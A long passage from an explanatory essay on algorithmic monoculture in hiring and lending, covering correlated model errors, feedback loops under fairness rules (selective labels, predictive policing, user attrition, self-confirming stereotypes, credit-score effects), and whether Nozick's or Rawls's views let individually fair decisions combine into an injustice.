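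Independent firms do so well here because an applicant's best score is informative about their value. If Alice's value is 0.1 higher than Bob's, a single firm will score Bob higher about 40% of the time. But if each has 25 scores, Bob's best will beat Alice's only about 3% of the time. Both are likely to get at least one score with close to the maximum possible error in their favour, so Alice's best score is usually higher because her value is higher. As the number of firms grows, the market comes close to hiring only the best people, even though the firms share no information.

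This depends on the kind of error firms make. *Wisdom and Foolishness of Noisy Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2024) extends the analysis to long-tailed errors, where firms occasionally overrate someone enormously. An applicant's best score then mostly reflects whether some firm greatly overrated them. With enough firms, everyone has the same chance of a place regardless of ability. Exponentially distributed errors fall between these extremes, and in simulations with them, adding colleges made little difference to who got in.

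Nobody has established which kind of error real employers make. If errors follow a bell curve, as is commonly assumed, polyculture does better than a shared model, but it might not in a market where a few interviewers are fooled by candidates who bluff.

### Who ends up without a job?

If the number of places is fixed, a shared model doesn't change how many people miss out, but it can change who does. In Peng and Garg's model, when errors have short tails and there are many firms, a shared model is more likely to leave out people the firms would have hired with perfect information. Peng and Garg leave aside the possibility that a shared model spreads a racial or social bias through the whole market.

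Hedden and Raghavan take up that possibility with an example of 100 candidates and 90 firms that each hire one person. A small group can be left jobless under either monoculture or polyculture. Monoculture seems more dangerous, because a single biased algorithm could rank all the group's members in the bottom ten, while 90 different algorithms are unlikely to all do so. But under polyculture the group can miss out even if no algorithm ranks its members at the bottom. A person whom all 90 firms rank second gets no job if each firm's first choice is a different person who takes the job.

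The comparison therefore depends on what we know about the algorithms. If their rankings are random, then under either system any ten people are as likely as any other ten to end up jobless. If every available algorithm has an extreme bias against one group or another, monoculture is certain to shut some group out, while polyculture may not. If none has such a bias, monoculture can't shut out a whole group of ten, but polyculture still could by accident. Hedden and Raghavan think none of these cases is obviously more realistic than the others. They also note that discrimination may be easier to find and correct in one algorithm than in the combined results of many.

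This answers the claim that monoculture must be worse for some group, but total exclusion is an extreme test, because a group can get fewer jobs without disappearing from the workforce. The language models that Bone and colleagues tested all chose older applicants less often. The fixed-places argument doesn't make that less of a problem, because the total number of people hired stays the same when older people lose jobs to younger ones.

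A group can also do worse without receiving lower scores on average. *Correlation of Rankings in Matching Markets* (2025) examines groups that have the same distribution of scores at each college but whose scores are more or less correlated between colleges. Suppose two colleges each accept 30% of both groups. The colleges always agree about members of the first group but judge members of the second independently. Members of both groups have a 30% chance of getting into their favourite college, but 70% of the first group end up with no place, compared with 49% of the second, because students in the second group who are rejected by one college may still be accepted by the other. This could happen if colleges know the first group only through a shared test score but have other information about the second.

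Another worry is that monoculture leaves the same people jobless year after year. Hedden and Raghavan answer that a decent algorithm updates its rankings as people gain experience, and that polyculture can be just as rigid. If two firms each hire one person, and one ranks Ana first, Ben second and Carl third while the other ranks them in reverse, Ben gets no job. He still gets none if both firms reverse their rankings the next year. Hedden and Raghavan add that if independent firms together judge merit more accurately, their choices may also be more stable, so the same people may stay unemployed.

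That last point weakens the comparison, though. Repeatedly losing out to better candidates is different from repeatedly losing out because of one mistaken score, and a shared model makes the mistaken score matter more. Pymetrics could reuse a person's game results for 330 days, so it had limited opportunity to notice any improvement in that time.

### Does passing a screen matter in itself?

The fixed-places argument works for jobs because their number is limited and nobody takes more than one. The number of interviews is also limited, but one applicant can get several. In the simulated job market in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, 75% of applicants got no interview when 20 firms shared a model, compared with about 20% when each firm used a different one. So a shared model can greatly reduce the number of people who get an interview, even if it has no effect on the number who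 get jobs.

Kathleen Creel thinks this matters because applicants have a chance at a job only if a human will consider them. Hedden and Raghavan say that view is like claiming a team that misses the playoffs never had a chance to win the championship. The team had a chance when the season began, just as an applicant has one while preparing the application.

The comparison fits an applicant who can still influence the result. It fits less well when a firm reuses a stored score, because the result may be settled before the person applies. The applicant then can't change it, even if nobody knows yet what it will be.

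Hedden and Raghavan accept that passing a screen can have some value even without a job offer. It can encourage applicants, an interview is useful practice, and being considered by a person may be good in itself. If so, that is a reason to spread interviews more widely, since a first interview probably helps someone more than a twentieth. They think the benefit is usually small. That seems right for a recruiter's brief look at a résumé, but it is less convincing for interviews, which take up much of a firm's hiring effort and produce the information that later decisions rely on.

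### When firms compete for the same people

Concentrating interviews on a few people can also reduce the number of jobs that firms fill. In *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture*, Baek, Bastani and Chen (2025) model firms that all see the same score for each applicant, which is the applicant's chance of passing an interview. Each firm can interview only a limited share of applicants and wants to hire as many as possible. Everyone who passes gets an offer, and applicants with several offers accept one at random.

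Suppose two firms can each interview 200 of 1,000 applicants, scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and anyone who passes at one firm would pass at the other. If both firms interview the top 200, about 180 people pass and get jobs. If they divide the top 400 between them instead, about 320 do. This split is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither firm could do better by changing its choice alone.

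The difference grows with the number of firms. If ten firms can each interview 50 people, they hire about 49 people in total if they all interview the top 50, and about 375 if they divide up the top 500. Baek and colleagues prove that as interview capacity shrinks towards zero, the ratio of the larger total to the smaller approaches the number of firms. They also find that firms acting in their own interest can do nearly as well as a central planner assigning the interviews.

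To get there, firms need to know how many competitors are interviewing each applicant, and the score doesn't include this. A firm could try to learn it from experience, but it would have to interview 162 applicants from each of two pools to tell, with 90% reliability, a pool where 10% of interviews lead to a hire from one where 15% do. Baek and colleagues conclude that the platform supplying the scores should tell firms how much competition there is.

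Baek and colleagues' model allows only one round of interviews. A real firm that fails to fill a job can go back to the applicants and try again, which brings the outcome closer to Peng and Garg's market, where every job gets filled. They also compare strategies under monoculture, not monoculture with polyculture, though independent rankings would tend to spread interviews out too. Hedden and Raghavan treat congestion as a small exception to the fixed-places argument. Its size depends on how often firms give up or delay after a failed search, which neither paper measures.

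### When the number of places can change

Hedden and Raghavan extend their argument to college places and loans. Colleges have a fixed number of seats, lenders have a roughly fixed amount of money to lend, and borrowers can take on only so much debt. The argument is strong for colleges but weaker for loans, because a lender that finds too few acceptable borrowers may lend less or put the money elsewhere. If lenders approve anyone above a fixed standard, they will approve more people in total when they judge applicants independently, as happened when Ray and colleagues added a second lender to their simulated market. The argument is weaker for the same reason when an employer would rather leave a job empty than hire someone with a low score.

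With other goods, one person can receive several. In Hedden and Raghavan's example, if all the juries used the same ranking, one actor could win every film award, leaving fewer actors with a prize. They expect competition to limit this, because nobody would watch the later ceremonies if the winner were already known. Drug companies would likewise not all pursue the compound that a shared algorithm ranks first, since only one of them can patent it.

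Competition offers less protection where there is no scarcity. One patient's correct diagnosis doesn't prevent another patient from getting one. If two medical models fail on the same patients, more people are left without a correct diagnosis from either model than if the models had the same error rates but failed on different patients. Hedden and Raghavan leave medicine and criminal justice to future work, so their conclusion that monoculture is fairly harmless applies mainly to hiring and similar markets.

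### Can a more accurate algorithm lead to worse hires?

Even when every job gets filled, a shared model can affect how good the hires are. Kleinberg and Raghavan consider two firms that each hire one person, in random order. Each can use its own human evaluator or an algorithm available to both. The algorithm is more accurate than either evaluator, but firms that use it get identical rankings, whereas the evaluators make independent mistakes.

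Suppose three candidates are worth 10, 5 and 0 to a firm. Rankings follow the Mallows model, in which a ranking becomes less likely the more pairs of candidates it puts in the wrong order. Each extra wrong pair multiplies a ranking's probability by 0.5 for the human evaluators and by 0.46 for the algorithm, so the evaluators put the best candidate first 57% of the time and the algorithm 60%. The table gives the average value of a firm's hire.

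| | Other firm uses a human | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses a human | 6.21 | 6.14 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 6.38 | 6.18 |

Each firm gets a better hire by using the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But when both use it, each firm's hire averages 6.18, less than the 6.21 they would get if both used humans. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which adding a road to a network can slow everyone down.

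The loss arises when the second firm hires. If it uses the same ranking as its competitor, it has to take that ranking's second choice. If it makes its own ranking, it assesses the remaining candidates afresh and may find someone the other ranking placed too low. Kleinberg and Raghavan give the example of a committee hiring two people. After choosing the first, the committee may do better to meet again and re-rank the others than to take the runner-up from its original list.

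They prove that the paradox can arise whenever two conditions hold. The first is that when two independent rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's first choice is still better, on average, than its second. The other is that a firm hiring second does better when the firm before it used a less accurate ranking, since that leaves better people available. Both conditions always hold in the Mallows model, so in that model, for every level of human accuracy, some more accurate algorithm makes the firms collectively worse off. In some other models, monoculture makes no difference. In one case with 15 candidates, a firm did better by sharing its competitor's ranking than by using an equally accurate one of its own.

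The losses in their examples are modest. In one, the average hire was about 4% worse, and in another, with three firms, each firm's average fell from 0.552 to 0.551. A much more accurate algorithm would improve hiring even if everyone used it. The paradox therefore matters most when a new algorithm is only slightly better than what it replaces.

### How large can the loss be?

Both this result and Peng and Garg's model assume that the decision-makers under polyculture make independent mistakes. Hedden and Raghavan object that people don't. Hiring managers tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with foreign accents, for example. If 25 managers all mark down the same accent, asking more of them won't correct the error. A realistic polyculture would therefore lose some of the advantage it has in these models.

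Firms can also limit the damage by choosing where to get their advice. Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, generalise the two-firm model to any number of firms and sources of advice, some shared and some private. They prove that when each firm chooses the source that is best for itself, the total value of the people hired is at least half of what the best combination of choices would give.

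The proof compares the firms' actual choices with the best possible ones. It depends on how much of the value in the best arrangement comes from candidates whom earlier firms have already taken in the actual market. If that share is at least half, the actual hires are worth at least half of the best total. If it is less than half, most of the best total is still available to firms that switch to the source they would use in the best arrangement. Since no firm in equilibrium gains by switching, the firms must already be getting at least that much.

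Firms can together lose almost half the value they could get from hiring. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine many firms and a huge number of candidates, of whom one is worth 1, another is worth slightly less, and the rest are worth nothing. One shared algorithm always finds the best candidate but ranks everyone else at random. Another puts both good candidates near the top, but in random positions. If every firm uses the first algorithm, one firm hires the best candidate and the others almost certainly hire nobody of value. If every firm used the second, they would hire both good candidates, for a total of almost 2. But no firm wants to switch from the first algorithm alone, because it would give up its chance at the best candidate for a roughly equal chance at a slightly worse one.

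Hedden and Raghavan describe the possible loss as modest. A loss of half the value would not be modest, but it occurs only in a contrived example, and they expect most cases to be much milder. The bound also requires that, with everyone else's position fixed, a ranking be at least as likely to put any two candidates in the right order as in the wrong one. A model biased against a group can violate this condition. If it can be up to twice as likely to get a pair wrong as right, the guarantee falls from half of the best total to a fifth. With no limit on the bias, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of firms. Because the bound concerns total value, it does not protect any particular candidate, and a market could easily meet it while every firm passed over the same capable person.

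Hedden and Raghavan's most constructive reply is that a monoculture can use an ensemble, a single algorithm that combines many. In their simulations, 1,000 candidates had true values drawn from a bell curve, and each independent estimate of a candidate's value had an error with half as much spread. Polyculture beat a single shared estimate, but a shared ranking based on the average of all the firms' estimates beat both. The ensemble uses every firm's information in each hiring decision, whereas polyculture uses only one firm's.

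Such a system would be expensive to build. If one firm gives applicants a personality test and another studies their social media, a central vendor would have to do both, perhaps for little extra accuracy. To combine the opinions of human managers, it would have to ask all of them about every candidate, which would defeat much of the purpose of automation. Hedden and Raghavan concede this, and argue that competition helps here too, because a firm that collects new information can find good people whom the shared algorithm overlooks. An ensemble would make fewer mistakes, but it would still give every firm the same ranking, so anyone it misjudged would face the same mistake everywhere.

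### Does a shared model stop firms from learning?

A firm learns how good someone is mainly by hiring them. If it always hires the people who look best on current evidence, it may never find out that it underrated someone else. Hedden and Raghavan consider this perhaps the most compelling objection to monoculture.

They study it with a bandit problem, named after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine. People take turns choosing between two options, each with an unknown probability of paying off, and everyone picks the one with the better average so far. If the better option has an unlucky start, people stop choosing it and never discover their mistake. Under monoculture, everyone sees the full history of results. Under polyculture, people are divided into groups that all see the same small initial sample, but after that each group sees only its own results.

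Suppose that, given the initial sample, a group has a 10% chance of settling permanently on the worse option. Under monoculture, society then has a 10% chance of never learning which option is better. With five separate groups, the chance that all five settle on the worse option is 0.1⁵, or 0.001%. If one group settles on the better option while the others stay with the worse one, someone who later pools the results will have plenty of evidence about both. Hedden and Raghavan prove that over a long enough period, polyculture is always more likely to identify the better option.

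Real platforms have ways to avoid this trap. Hedden and Raghavan note that Google, Netflix and LinkedIn deliberately show users some results that don't look best, to see how those results do. Differences in users' tastes can produce similar experiments by accident. An algorithm can also favour candidates whose quality is uncertain. Hedden and Raghavan cite research by Danielle Li, Lindsey Raymond and Peter Bergman on a Fortune 500 company's hiring data. In that research, an algorithm of this kind selected a more diverse set of candidates than algorithms that picked those with the highest estimated quality.

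Hiring also differs from the bandit problem because two firms can't hire the same person. Even with a shared ranking, most firms have to hire from further down the list, so they learn about people who didn't look best. To test whether this makes up for sharing a ranking, Hedden and Raghavan simulated 100 candidates over 200 rounds of hiring, with various numbers of firms. Polyculture still produced better hires, and at the end an outside observer could identify the best candidates more accurately. An ensemble that pooled all the firms' initial information made better hires than either system, and the observer could identify the best candidates about as accurately as under polyculture.

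The simulation favors all of these systems by assuming that every firm learns how well every other firm's employees perform, which employers rarely publish. In any version, the firms learn nothing more about a candidate whom none of them hires, so if they all start with the same estimate and it is too low, it can stay wrong indefinitely.

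## How do feedback loops widen gaps when each decision meets a fairness rule?

An employer that trains its next hiring model on its own staff has no performance data for the people it rejected, so its past decisions limit what that model can learn. Other feedback loops change people, for example by lowering their credit scores or giving them less reason to get training. In each of the models below, every decision follows a rule that seems fair, but a gap between groups still appears or grows.

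### Missing outcomes for rejected people

Researchers call this problem "selective labels". A label is the outcome that a model learns to predict. In an example from *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), a court can find out what defendants do after it releases them on bail, but not what detained defendants would have done.

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, show how retraining can make a mistake permanent. In a lending version of their example, every applicant would repay, but nine in ten are of one type and the rest of another. The lender's model has one adjustable number that sets how strongly it favours the rarer type. The lender accepts everyone if the number is zero, but only the rarer type if it is any higher. Those borrowers all repay, so retraining on them pushes the number to its maximum,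 whereas retraining on all applicants would set it to zero. The lender treats people of the same type alike and never makes a bad loan, so it cannot tell from its own records that it is rejecting 90% of applicants by mistake.

Statisticians can correct for missing outcomes, but they need evidence about people like those who were rejected. For exact estimates, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) assumes "overlap", meaning that people with any given characteristics have some chance of acceptance. A hard cut-off leaves no overlap below it, but other decision-makers can provide some if they accept people whom the cut-off would reject.

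Suppose ten employers decide independently, and each accepts 5% of the people whom a model would reject. About 40% of those people then get accepted by at least one employer, and their work shows whether the model was right about them. If all ten employers adopt the model with the same cut-off, that share falls to zero. No employer then has evidence that could correct the model's mistakes about the people it rejects, as in the bandit problem once everyone has stopped choosing the better option.

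Real markets are usually less uniform. At pymetrics, Bommasani and colleagues found 142 pairs of employers that shared at least one model, out of about 12,000 possible pairs. A milder loop is still possible, because pymetrics trained each model on a client's current staff. If the client had hired mainly people an earlier model recommended, the new model would learn to favor similar people. The records don't include hiring decisions, so we can't tell from them whether this happened.

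Missing outcomes also make gaps between groups hard to measure. Equal opportunity compares approval rates among people who would succeed, but a lender doesn't know how many rejected applicants would have repaid. It could predict the missing outcomes. Suppose the predictions understate repayment among rejected applicants by 10 percentage points, and the lender rejects 60% of one group and 30% of the other. Its estimate of the overall repayment rate is 6 points too low for the first group and 3 points too low for the second, although the predictions are equally wrong about rejected applicants in both. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) gives conditions that guarantee a limit on the true gap. They require the measured gap to stay within half that limit.

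### Patrols that follow recorded crime

Police who patrol where they have already recorded crime face a similar problem. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, model it with an urn of coloured balls. One officer covers two areas, A and B. Each red ball stands for a recorded crime in A, and each black ball for one in B. Every day has two steps:

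1. The officer draws a ball at random, puts it back, and patrols the area that matches its colour.
2. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn.

The same rule gives each area patrols in proportion to its recorded crime. Suppose the urn starts with one ball of each colour. If the first recorded crime is in A, A's chance of the next patrol rises from a half to two thirds, which makes the next recorded crime more likely to be in A too. Even if both areas have the same crime rate, their shares of patrols settle at a random split rather than returning to half, and with this starting point every split is equally likely. There is a 20% chance that one of the areas will end up with more than 90% of the patrols.

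Now suppose an officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. When patrols are evenly divided, B produces 52% of the new records. Once B gets 52% of patrols, it produces 55% of the new records, and so on. Ensign and colleagues prove that B's share tends towards 100%. But with rates this close, and leaving luck aside, the two areas would have to record tens of billions of crimes before B got 90% of the patrols. Early luck would affect the split of patrols much more than this small difference in rates.

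Larger differences take effect sooner. Ensign and colleagues ran the urn model with estimated drug-crime rates for two areas of Oakland, California, letting old records gradually expire. The area with more crime should have received 56.7% of patrols, in proportion to its crime, but its share approached 100% over 1,000 simulated days.

One correction is to discard more records from the places that police visit more. Suppose A gets 90% of 1,000 patrols. Its 900 patrols find 90 crimes, while B's 100 patrols find 11. Discarding 90% of A's records and 10% of B's leaves 9 from A and 9.9 from B, matching the true ratio of 10 to 11. In simulations, this brought patrols close to the correct shares in both the urn model and PredPol, a commercial policing program, though PredPol's predictions still fluctuated.

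Residents' crime reports also limit the drift, because people can call the police from areas that officers rarely visit. If reports and discoveries count equally, the paper's formula gives the busier Oakland area a share of about 60%, close to the correct 56.7%. This assumes that residents of both areas report crime at its true rate, which Ensign and colleagues acknowledge is doubtful.

The Oakland data are real, but the patrols are simulated, so this isn't field evidence of a runaway loop. The algorithm also affects how quickly gaps change. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) compared several algorithms in simulations of Baltimore. In 75% of scenarios, neighbourhood-level gaps changed most slowly under an algorithm that maps the density of crime over a long period. The study's two measures of racial gaps changed most slowly under that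 algorithm in only 50% and 37.5% of scenarios.

A similar loop could arise in recruitment if an employer divided its visits among universities according to how many good recruits it had already found at each. It would then find more recruits at the universities it visited more often, even if all of them were equally good.

### Users who leave

People who get poor service from a system may stop using it, and their data then disappear from its training set. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) studies this effect when a developer trains each new model to minimize average error. Every user counts equally in that average, and the first model may be equally accurate for every group.

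Suppose 1,000 new users from each of two groups join every month, and the share of each group that leaves each month equals its error rate. If both error rates are 20%, each group settles at 5,000 users, the size at which arrivals and departures balance. Then by chance one group becomes slightly larger. Retraining slightly lowers that group's error rate and raises the other's. More of the smaller group then leave, so the next retraining widens the gap in error rates. If the error rates end up at 10% and 50%, the groups settle at 10,000 and 2,000 users.

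Meanwhile, the average error rate has fallen from 20% to 16.7%, because fewer badly served users remain. A developer who watches only the average would think the system had improved. *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems* (2019) points out that overall accuracy can rise as a minority shrinks.

Equal treatment breaks down like this only under some conditions. Hashimoto and colleagues prove that it becomes unstable if helping one group hurts the other enough, relative to how readily people leave. In most runs of their simulation with two equal groups, one group's accuracy began to fall rapidly after about 300 rounds.

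The proposed way to stop the drift is to train the model to do well in the worst case instead of on average. The method gives extra weight to users with large errors, so the developer doesn't need to know who belongs to which group, only the smallest share of users that a group might make up. In the same simulation, the method kept accuracy at about 80%.

They also collected 1,000 survey responses from people who had used an autocomplete system to type tweets. Half of the participants typed in African-American English and half in Standard American English. In a simulation based on the responses, worst-case training raised retention among users of African-American English from 70% to 85% and slightly lowered satisfaction among users of Standard American English. The survey is real evidence of how service quality affects people's willingness to stay, but the feedback loop is simulated.

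This loop applies less directly to hiring, since applicants don't choose an employer's screening software. But some may stop applying to employers that use it. Hashimoto and colleagues also warn that their remedy is unsuitable for decisions such as loans and admissions, because it may not protect the groups that have suffered discrimination.

### Beliefs that confirm themselves

A prediction can also change what it predicts by changing what people do. Researchers call this performative prediction. In an example from *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a family buys more books after learning that a model uses the number of books at home to predict success at school.

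Valdrighi and colleagues call a model "performatively stable" if it is the best model for the population that results from using it. Repeated retraining leads to such a model if the population responds weakly enough and the developer can see everyone's outcomes. But a stable model can be accurate and still do harm. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that accurate prediction is always possible, no matter how predictions influence events, but that such predictions are often undesirable.

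In *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, Coate and Loury (1993) described a case of this kind in the labour market. Two groups are equally able and face the same costs of training for a better job. Employers see each worker's group and the result of an imperfect test, but not whether the worker has trained. They promote anyone they think is likely enough to be qualified, and they apply the same standard to both groups.

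Suppose 40% of qualified workers pass the test and 60% get an unclear result. Of unqualified workers, 80% fail and 20% get an unclear result. An employer loses three times as much by promoting an unqualified worker as it gains by promoting a qualified one, so it promotes only people with at least a 75% chance of being qualified. Workers' training costs are spread evenly between zero and the full value of the better job.

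| | Employers expect 80% of the group to be qualified | Employers expect 40% of the group to be qualified |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that someone with an unclear result is qualified | 92% | 67% |
| Results that lead to promotion | Pass or unclear | Pass only |
| A qualified worker's chance of promotion | 100% | 40% |
| An unqualified worker's chance of promotion | 20% | 0% |
| Increase in the chance of promotion from training | 80 points | 40 points |
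| Share of the group that trains | 80% | 40% |

Both beliefs turn out to be correct, so employers can keep holding a different belief about each group. They then promote 84% of the first group and 16% of the second, although the groups are equally able. Whether each decision is fair depends on which workers count as similar. Employers treat workers with the same estimated chance of being qualified alike. But when two workers from different groups have the same unclear result, employers promote only one of them.

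No single employer can break this loop, because workers decide whether to train before they know which employer will assess them. A vendor whose model set the standard for the whole market could change workers' incentives. *Performative Prediction* (2023) calls this kind of influence "performative power". The same vendor could also spread a mistaken belief to every employer.

Requiring employers to treat equal test results equally would give both groups the same reason to train. Coate and Loury reject this as impractical because a regulator would need to see everything an employer relies on. A regulator may be able to see this more easily when software makes the decision and records its inputs.

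They therefore study a rule that requires equal promotion rates. The rule is certain to end the stereotype under some conditions, for instance if the test reveals little about who has trained, but it can make matters worse in others. Suppose the disadvantaged group is 10% of workers. Employers would lose more by promoting fewer people from the majority than by promoting more from the minority, so they raise the minority's promotion rate to the majority's 84%. To reach that rate, they have to promote many people who failed the test, which gives the minority less reason to train. The market settles with only 20% of the minority training, half as many as before. Employers promote three quarters of those who fail, so an untrained worker has an 80% chance of promotion, and training raises that chance by only 20 percentage points.

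This result is a theorem about a simplified market. Dianat, Echenique and Yariv (2021) tested related policies in laboratory experiments, where firms received a subsidy for hiring workers from the group that faced discrimination. The subsidy almost eliminated discrimination while it lasted. After it ended, discrimination returned to its original level, though somewhat more slowly if the subsidy had been long. Participants' beliefs were slow to change, which helps explain why the benefits didn't last.

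### Equal lending rates that lower credit scores

Equal selection rates can also harm a group if being selected leaves its members worse off. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, consider a bank that lends to two groups. If repayment adds 75 points to a borrower's credit score and default subtracts 150, a loan raises the borrower's expected score only if the chance of repayment is above two thirds.

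Lending purely for profit can't lower a group's average score when the bank is more cautious than borrowers need it to be. For example, if a default costs the bank four times what it earns from a repaid loan, it makes money only on borrowers with at least an 80% chance of repaying.

Liu and colleagues draw an "outcome curve", which shows how a group's average score changes with the share of its members who get loans. Suppose 20 people in a disadvantaged group of 100 have a 90% chance of repaying, 20 have a 70% chance and 60 have a 40% chance, and a bank lends to the safest borrowers first.

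| Share of the group that gets a loan | Change in the group's average score |
|---|---|
| 20% | +10.5 |
| 40% | +12 |
| 60% | 0 |
| 80% | −12 |

With no fairness rule, the bank lends to 20% of this group. The group's average score would rise most if the bank lent to 40%, so somewhat more lending would help. Above 60%, lending lowers the average score.

Suppose there are also 900 people in an advantaged group, of whom 80% have a 90% chance of repaying and 20% have a 40% chance. A fairness rule requires equal lending rates. The bank makes most of its profit from the larger group, so rather than lend to fewer people in it, the bank lends to 80% of both groups. This raises the smaller group's lending rate from 20% to 80%, but many of the new borrowers default and the group's average score falls by 12 points.

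The result depends on the sizes of the groups. If the disadvantaged group were 30% of the population, losses on its loans would matter more to the bank, which would lend to 40% of each group. The disadvantaged group's average score would then rise by 12 points, more than it would without the rule. Liu and colleagues prove that both equal selection rates and equal opportunity can help or harm a group.

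They then applied the model to 301,536 US credit scores from 2003, using the same gain of 75 points and loss of 150. When a default cost the bank four times its profit on a repaid loan, equal lending rates lowered the average score of Black borrowers, while equal opportunity did not. When a default cost ten times as much as that profit, the bank lent more cautiously and neither rule lowered the average. The scores and repayment rates are real, but the score changes are assumptions, and the study didn't follow any borrowers over time.

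The model also covers only one round of lending and assumes that a refusal has no effect on the average score. If refusals do serious damage, equal rates would look better. Equal rates are also more likely to help if the bank underestimates a group's ability to repay, since it then lends that group too little. Liu and colleagues instead suggest maximising the disadvantaged group's average score while limiting how much profit the bank gives up. In the example above, the bank would stop at 40% if that limit were high enough. This approach requires a good forecast of how loans affect people, which a bank may not have.

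Jabbari and Wang (2026) are more optimistic about the long term in *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*. In their model of repeated selection, simple policies of investing in people can eliminate gaps between groups with little loss to the decision-maker.

### Gaps that start by chance

A gap can also arise between identical groups, even when decision-makers measure merit perfectly. *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (Pokharel, Sen and colleagues, 2025) models college admissions over many generations. Suppose there are 40 places and two groups of 100 people, with 55 highly qualified people in one group and 45 in the other. The college admits 22 from the first group and 18 from the second, so every highly qualified person has a 40% chance. But people who attend college are more likely to be highly qualified afterwards, and the next generation inherits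 the result.

Luck alone can create a gap between the groups, especially if they are small. Such gaps fade on average, but more slowly when college makes a bigger difference to people's prospects. If members of the leading group also get a slight advantage from its success, perhaps through better contacts, a gap that began by chance can become permanent. These results come from theory and simulation, and they imply that an employer whose selection rates are equal today could have unequal rates later without changing its rule.

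### Loops that involve language models

Language models could create a feedback loop through the people who work with them. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) cites hiring experiments in which people who worked with a moderately biased system copied its racial preferences almost exactly. It argues that the resulting decisions enter the text and feedback that developers use to train the next model.

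The experiments support only the first step, in which people copy the system. The later steps are plausible, but bias need not keep growing in one direction. In the tests by Gao, Jiang and Yan, none of the later models shared the 2023 model's preference for white names. Developers' choices can evidently outweigh what a model learns from past decisions.

Bias can also build up within a single hiring process, for instance when one model summarises a résumé and another ranks the summary. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) reviews research in which small disparities grew as models passed their output to one another or revised their own. Suppose a process has three stages, each passing older applicants at 90% of the rate for younger ones. Every stage is above the four-fifths threshold, but the impact ratio for the whole process is 0.9³, or about 0.73, which is below it.

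## Is anyone wronged if no single decision was unfair?

Many of these patterns can arise even when every decision-maker follows a reasonable rule. Philosophers disagree about whether such a pattern can wrong anyone, and two versions of Maya's story help test their arguments. In one, she would do all ten jobs well, but the vendor's model scores her results incorrectly, and every employer rejects her because of that error. In the other, the jobs are all in accounting, Maya can't do accounts, and the model correctly predicts that she would fail. Most people would find the mistaken rejections more troubling than the deserved ones, so anyone whose argument treats them alike needs to explain why.

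### Do fair steps always lead to a fair result?

The philosopher Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that if people start with what they are entitled to, and property then changes hands only through just steps such as voluntary sales and gifts, the outcome is just however unequal it is. In his best-known example, a million basketball fans each pay 25 cents to see the player Wilt Chamberlain, who ends the season $250,000 richer. The fans had a right to their money and chose to spend it this way, so Nozick thinks nobody has grounds for complaint.

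By the same reasoning, ten refusals can't add up to an injustice if each one was just. Any complaint Maya has must be against a particular employer for a particular decision.

Dwork and Ilvento proved that individually fair decisions can combine into a system that isn't individually fair, but this doesn't refute Nozick. They judge the combined outcome by a similarity metric, whereas Nozick denies that an outcome can be judged apart from how it came about. If he is right, it is almost true by definition that just steps preserve justice.

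John Rawls argued that a bargain is fair only under certain conditions, and that many separate bargains can gradually destroy those conditions even if each one is fair when people make it. Suppose every sale, wage contract and bequest in a society starts out fair. After several generations, a few families may still own most of the property. Their children then get better schooling and more political influence, and people with few alternatives have to accept whatever terms these families offer. These later bargains are unfair, even though no earlier buyer or seller did anything wrong.

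Rawls called the conditions that need protecting "background justice". People can't maintain it just by dealing honestly with one another, so institutions must maintain it, for example through inheritance taxes and public education. He compared such rules to the draft in professional basketball, which gives last season's weakest teams the first choice of new players. The draft keeps the league balanced, even though no team did anything wrong by winning.

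### Why not apply Rawls's principles to each decision?

Rawls (1978), in *The Basic Structure as Subject*, takes the first subject of justice to be the "basic structure" of society, meaning how its major institutions, including the constitution, property law, the economy and the family, fit together. He proposes two principles for it. One guarantees equal basic liberties. The other allows social and economic inequalities only if everyone has fair equality of opportunity to reach the better positions and the inequalities do the most for the least advantaged (the difference principle). Fair equality of opportunity means that people with the same talent and willingness to use it have the same prospects, whatever class they come from.

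Rawls wanted a division of labour in which institutions keep background conditions fair, so that people and firms can pursue their own aims without working out how each choice affects the worst-off members of society. An employer filling one vacancy couldn't work this out anyway, because it doesn't know what other employers will decide.

Applying the difference principle to one decision at a time can also defeat its purpose. Suppose a government runs two training schemes for Priya and Sam. Each scheme has an equal version, in which both gain 3, and an unequal version, in which one gains 9 and the other gains 2. Sam would get the 9 in the first scheme, and Priya in the second. If the government applies the principle to each scheme separately, it chooses the equal version both times, because whoever gains least then gets 3 instead of 2. Priya and Sam end up with 6 each, but they would have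 had 11 each if the government had chosen the unequal version both times.

An employer therefore doesn't breach Rawls's principles by rejecting the applicant with the worst prospects. Checking each employer's decisions can't show that the background is just, but Maya's ten rejections don't show that it is unjust. If the background is just and everyone follows the rules, Rawls accepts whatever distribution results.

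A Rawlsian complaint therefore has to be about institutions. Suppose Maya can't do accounts because her family was too poor for her to study. Her rejections may then point to a failure of fair equality of opportunity, even though every employer judged her correctly. The remedy would be to change schooling rather than hiring.

The mistaken rejections fit Rawls's principles less well. Maya has the same talent as the people who get the jobs, but her prospects are worse because of a quirk in a model, which may have nothing to do with her class. Rawls does say that a theory of justice can't ignore how bad luck, including involuntary unemployment, affects people's life prospects. This could support unemployment insurance or retraining for Maya, but it doesn't show that the vendor or the employers owed her a different decision.

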